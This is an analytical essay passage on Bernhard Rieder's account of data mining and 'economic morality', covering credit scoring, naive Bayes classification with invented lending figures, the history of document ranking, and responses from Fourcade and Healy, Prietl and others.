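Rieder's interest in antitrust comes from his account of how data help companies enter new markets. Advertising networks used to follow people through cookies, small files in a browser, and could not easily tell that a phone and a laptop belonged to the same person. Facebook had 1.44 billion users who logged in on all their devices. It could connect these devices by writing users' Facebook IDs into the cookies of Atlas, its advertising service, which let it enter the business with an advantage over competitors.

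Breaking up such a company would reduce its power, but it might do little for the borrower without savings. In the earlier example of two lenders, competition pushed the second to copy the first, and more lenders could increase the pressure to find and price every small difference in risk. A ban on using certain data would bind all competitors equally, and compensation would help the borrower directly, for example by covering the extra €91. These two measures fit the essay's argument better than antitrust, but Rieder doesn't explain how compensation would work or who would pay for it.

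Fourcade and Healy reached much the same diagnosis from economic sociology. Their article appeared online on 8 December 2016, sixteen days before Rieder's essay, and does not cite him. They argue that organizations collect data partly because everyone expects them to, and that people's scores become a kind of capital that brings them better prices and kinder treatment. They also suggest why people might accept the results as just, which Rieder says little about. Scores appear to record only behaviour, and people tend to see behaviour as a matter of choice, so a missed payment looks like a bad decision and a bill paid by a parent looks like a good one. This explanation still needs evidence, and Fourcade and Healy say they don't know how far the tendency will go.

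A person with a low score can be very profitable, so organizations do not always prefer people with good records, contrary to the simplest version of economic morality. Vulnerability is a liability for the person who has it, as Rieder says, but some businesses profit from it. Companies pay well for lists of people with gambling problems, for instance.

Fourcade and Healy also expect individual scores to be harder to contest than a rule against a whole group, so the political argument Rieder wants may be slow to start. Yet lenders still sort people into categories such as "subprime", and everyone in a category faces similar prices and terms. Fourcade and Healy think new social classes could form this way. Subprime borrowers share an interest, though they may have no way to identify one another.

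## The argument in Engines of Order and in other scholars' work

Rieder returned to the essay's argument in *Engines of Order*, a history of information ordering, his term for searching, ranking, filtering, classifying and recommending by computer. The first chapter reuses passages from the essay and parts of a 2017 article on how markets and algorithms "think".

### Diversity as one condition among three

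The abstract puts social diversity at the centre of the argument. In the book, diversity is one of three conditions, along with computerization and information overload. Rieder uses them to explain why organizations widely adopted machine learning only around the turn of the century, although it existed by the 1960s.

Computerization means that people do more and more through software that can record their behaviour and respond to it. An online shop, for example, can compare a visitor's location and browsing history with those of millions of other people, estimate the best price and display it in a fraction of a second. A shopkeeper with good sales records might estimate this too, but could hardly change the price tag for each customer. In his 2018 Vienna lecture, Rieder had already put computerization first among four aspects of data mining.

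Complaints about information overload predate the web. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush wrote that a "growing mountain of research" was bogging scientists down. The web extended the problem from documents to products and people, because it made offering something to a large audience almost free. Spam is an extreme case, since sending a million emails costs very little.

These additions improve the explanation. Diversity alone can't account for the timing, because Beck and Giddens had described varied ways of life by the early 1990s, well before lenders could read Facebook profiles. But the additions also narrow the argument's reach. Engineers would need a way to rank technical papers even in a society without inequality, so the essay's claims apply to only part of information ordering.

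Rieder's vocabulary also changes. Neither chapter 1 nor chapter 6, on machine learning, uses the phrase "economic morality" or cites Ansgar Allen, from whom Rieder took it. The concern remains in chapter 6's passage on the payday lender, where Rieder worries about systems that can examine "every small act or preference" for its economic significance. This claim is more modest than the abstract's claim about a guiding principle, and easier to support, because it describes only what organizations can do.

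### Why the methods matter

In the essay's abstract, Rieder declines to critique the methods behind big data, but most of *Engines of Order* is about methods. It covers four families of them: databases, ways of turning texts into numbers, machine learning, and network algorithms such as PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by their links. The PageRank chapter grew out of a 2012 article, and the machine learning chapter out of *Scrutinizing an algorithmic technique* (2017). Rieder was therefore studying methods both before and after he wrote the essay, and the book brings the two lines of work together rather than marking a change of mind.

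Rieder studies algorithmic techniques, which are documented methods that developers can reuse and adapt. A technique is more general than an algorithm, which is an exact sequence of steps. He explains the difference with computer scientist Donald Knuth's catalogue of ways to sort a list. One technique is to take the items one at a time and insert each in its proper place, as many bridge players do with their cards. Another is to swap any two items in the wrong order until no such pairs remain. Each technique leads to several algorithms.

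Studying techniques also helps with the problem of secrecy. Outsiders can't inspect the program that filters Facebook's News Feed, but they can learn how classifiers generally work, because developers rely on published research and free software. Rieder admits that this is not enough to explain any particular system, because its developers still have to make decisions such as whether "lend" and "lending" count as the same word.

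Such decisions can affect people even when the data and the goal stay the same. In the earlier example, a lender treated a night application and a prepaid phone as separate warnings, and so estimated a 25% risk of default for anyone with both. But suppose the two usually go together.

| Invented figures | People | With a prepaid phone | Phone owners who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied at night | 220 | 176 | 32 (18.2%) |
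| Applied by day | 780 | 104 | 8 (7.7%) |

Prepaid phones are still one and a half times as common among defaulters (40 of 100) as among repayers (240 of 900), so a naive Bayes classifier still produces 25%. But the default rates in the table match those for all night applicants and all day applicants. Once the lender knows the hour, the phone adds no information, so the classifier has in effect counted the same evidence twice.

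If the lender earns €100 on each repaid loan and loses €400 on each default, it makes money as long as fewer than 20% of borrowers default. The naive method would turn away all 176 night applicants with prepaid phones, although lending to them would have earned €1,600. A method that took the connection into account would accept them, so a rival with better software might win these customers. Rieder notes, however, that the more complex methods need much more computing power as the number of traits grows.

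The essay's argument needs correcting because some of the unequal treatment people receive comes from the choice of technique, not only from an unequal society and a lender's goal. Better engineering could remove the part that comes from the technique.

### From sorting documents to sorting people

Chapter 6 traces the Bayes classifier to M. E. Maron, a physicist turned philosopher who worked on finding documents by computer. In the late 1950s, indexers described documents with keywords, and a keyword either applied to a document or didn't. Maron wanted to express the degree to which a keyword applied, so in 1960 he and his colleague J. L. Kuhns proposed that indexers give each keyword a weight between 0 and 1. Someone who searched for "hydraulics" would then see a paper with a weight of 0.7 for that keyword before one with a weight of 0.3.

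Maron also wanted the ranking to reflect how often people used each document. If the second paper had three times as many readers as the first, its score would be 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for the first, and it would rank higher. More people would then find it, which would raise its score again. Rieder points out that a detail like this may improve the results for users and still give a lasting advantage to whatever is already popular.

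In 1961 Maron tried to do without human indexers, whom he considered slow, unreliable and biased. He took 405 abstracts of scientific papers and chose some as examples of each subject category. He discarded words that were very common, very rare or spread evenly across the categories, and kept 90 "clue words". The program weighed these words much as a spam filter does and used them to classify other abstracts. Maron had no theory of what the texts meant and wanted only "reasonably good predictions" of their subjects. He still needed someone to sort the examples, but not to describe every document.

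The same arithmetic can be applied to things other than documents, because a program needs only a list of traits, called a feature vector, for each item. Rieder quotes the French information scholar Olivier Ertzscheid, who remarked that in such a system "a human being is merely a document like any other". An early step in this direction was a program for recommending novels that Elaine Rich described in 1983. It represented each reader by traits such as interests, politics and tolerance of violence, and adjusted those traits as the reader responded to its suggestions.

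| Case | What the traits describe | Examples of traits | Source of examples or feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maron's experiment | A scientific abstract | Clue words | Abstracts already sorted by subject |
| Spam filter | An email | Words, images, time of sending | The user's own spam reports |
| Rich's program | A reader | Interests, politics | The reader's responses to suggested books |
| Payday lender | A loan applicant | Items in a Facebook profile | Earlier borrowers who repaid or defaulted |

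The technique is similar in all four cases, but the relationship between the people involved differs. The owner of an inbox decides what counts as spam and benefits when the filter gets it right. Rich's readers supplied their own traits and got book recommendations in return. A loan applicant also supplies the traits, but the lender chooses the goal and keeps the profit. The essay's argument begins to apply in cases like the loan, where a system sorts people for somebody else's purposes.

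Rieder's history explains where the technique came from better than why lenders wanted it. Credit scoring has its own history of regulation and record-keeping, which Fourcade and Healy describe. Rieder accepts the sociologist David Beer's view that big data belongs to a long tradition of measuring populations, but adds that many of its methods come from work on text documents.

### Impartial procedures and partial goals

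Rieder ends "Social Diversification", the section of the book closest to the essay, by describing algorithmic techniques as "seemingly impartial ways to pursue deeply partial objectives". A lender's classifier is impartial in that it applies the same arithmetic to everyone, but its objective is partial because the lender chose it to serve the lender's own interests. When the lender uses the classifier to charge borrowers without savings more, it is following its own rules, unlike a loan officer who breaks them by turning down a neighbour out of spite. A company can therefore correctly defend its procedure as even-handed without having to defend its goal.

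Chapter 6 also describes one way companies can justify their goals. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson began to develop what became known as revealed preference, the idea that economists can learn what people want from what they buy, without a theory of their psychology. Rieder argues that online platforms rely on similar reasoning. If people stay on a site longer, they must like it, so a company that aims for more time on site is giving its users what they want.

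He calls this logic circular. Suppose, for example, a music service recommends a song to 100 people and 30 play it. The company can count 30 satisfied preferences, but some of those people may have played the song only because it was the first thing they saw. The service could leave the song out for another 100 people, chosen at random, and compare the results. Rieder describes such experiments as part of how companies develop their products. The comparison would show whether the recommendation increased listening, but not whether people were glad they had listened.

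Revealed preference also works much better as a defence of platforms than of lenders. Someone who plays a song has at least chosen it, whereas a borrower who misses a payment because the boiler broke has not revealed a preference for defaulting. To justify the higher price, a lender would need something closer to what the essay calls economic morality, such as the principle that people should pay for the risks they bring.

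The music service is also an example of what Rieder means by an "engine". He takes the word from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argues in *An Engine, Not a Camera* that financial theories change the markets they describe. An ordering technique becomes an engine when its results go back into the setting the data came from. This complicates the essay's claim that data mining "reveals" a society's inequalities. If a company shows adverts for expensive holidays only to people it has classified as wealthy, only they can click on the adverts, and the next round of data will appear to confirm the classification.

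Rieder argues that the techniques are "far from 'neutral'" because of how they are distributed across society, which could change who has power over whom. He does not conclude that they favour one side by nature. He says a developer can install a free machine learning package and train a first classifier in little more than an hour. A loan applicant could install the same software, but would have no records of past borrowers to train a classifier on and no power to set an interest rate.

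The book's main proposal is "technical culture", a term from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon for a wider understanding of technology as something people make and can make differently. Rieder writes that this is "certainly not enough" to solve the concrete problems. It could help people ask which goal a system serves, and the prepaid phone example suggests they should also ask about the technique. But even if the borrower without savings understood the credit score perfectly, they would still pay €91 more, so technical culture does not replace the legal limits and compensation that Rieder suggested in Vienna.

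### Other scholars on the same problem

Coté and colleagues call the essay a "provocative argument" and do not dispute it. They use it mainly for the claim that a system can be influential without always being right. A spam filter only has to work most of the time before people rely on it, and they follow Rieder in applying this to other areas of society. They also read the essay as saying that data mining has extended people's unquestioned acceptance of "productivity, performance, and merit".

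The editors themselves are interested in Foucault's idea that new forms of knowledge create new kinds of people to be governed. Foucault's example was the sexual deviant, and theirs is the "bad credit subject" whom a lender identifies from social network data. This adds to Rieder's account by suggesting that a score may create a category as well as detect a difference. But the editors are not detached readers, since Rieder thanks Coté and Gerbaudo, among others, in the book for invitations that helped him develop its ideas.

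Carolin Gerlitz's article in the same issue provides a basis for an objection. As Coté and colleagues summarize it, she argues that social media data have several conflicting kinds of value, because a platform has to satisfy users, advertisers, media companies and other partners. A "like" may be a friendly gesture to the person who gives it and a sign of consumer demand to an advertiser. If Gerlitz is right, economic morality is unlikely to be the only principle at work on a platform. Rieder could answer that when these values conflict, the platform's owners decide which takes priority. That answer is more convincing for a lender, which has one main use for its data, than for a platform that would lose its advertisers if its users left.

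Prietl (2019), in *Big Data*, makes a parallel argument from feminist studies of science. She objects that words such as "bias" and "error" suggest that a system would be objective without its faults. One of her examples is a 2015 study which found that Google showed adverts for management jobs more often to people whose browser profiles identified them as men. Google does not disclose how its system chooses adverts, but Prietl assumes that the system had picked up a real pattern, the shortage of women in senior positions. By acting on this pattern, the system would give women less encouragement to apply and so help to preserve the shortage.

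Rieder and Prietl both draw on the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who argued that data mining lets organizations act without understanding why a pattern exists. For Prietl, the failure to ask why is itself a cause of inequality, because it makes the results of past discrimination look like plain facts, while Rieder puts more weight on the organization's goal. His view fits the credit example better, since a lender may know why people without savings default more often and charge them more anyway. Prietl's view better fits an employer that wants more women to apply and doesn't realize that its advertising works against that goal.

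Citing Renyi Hong's research on personnel departments, she also notes that demands for "hard numbers" tend to neglect emotional work, which women mostly do and which is difficult to count. A focus on accurate prediction can hide this problem. Even if an employer predicts every employee's sales correctly, an employee who spends an hour calming an angry customer will score badly if a colleague makes the sale.
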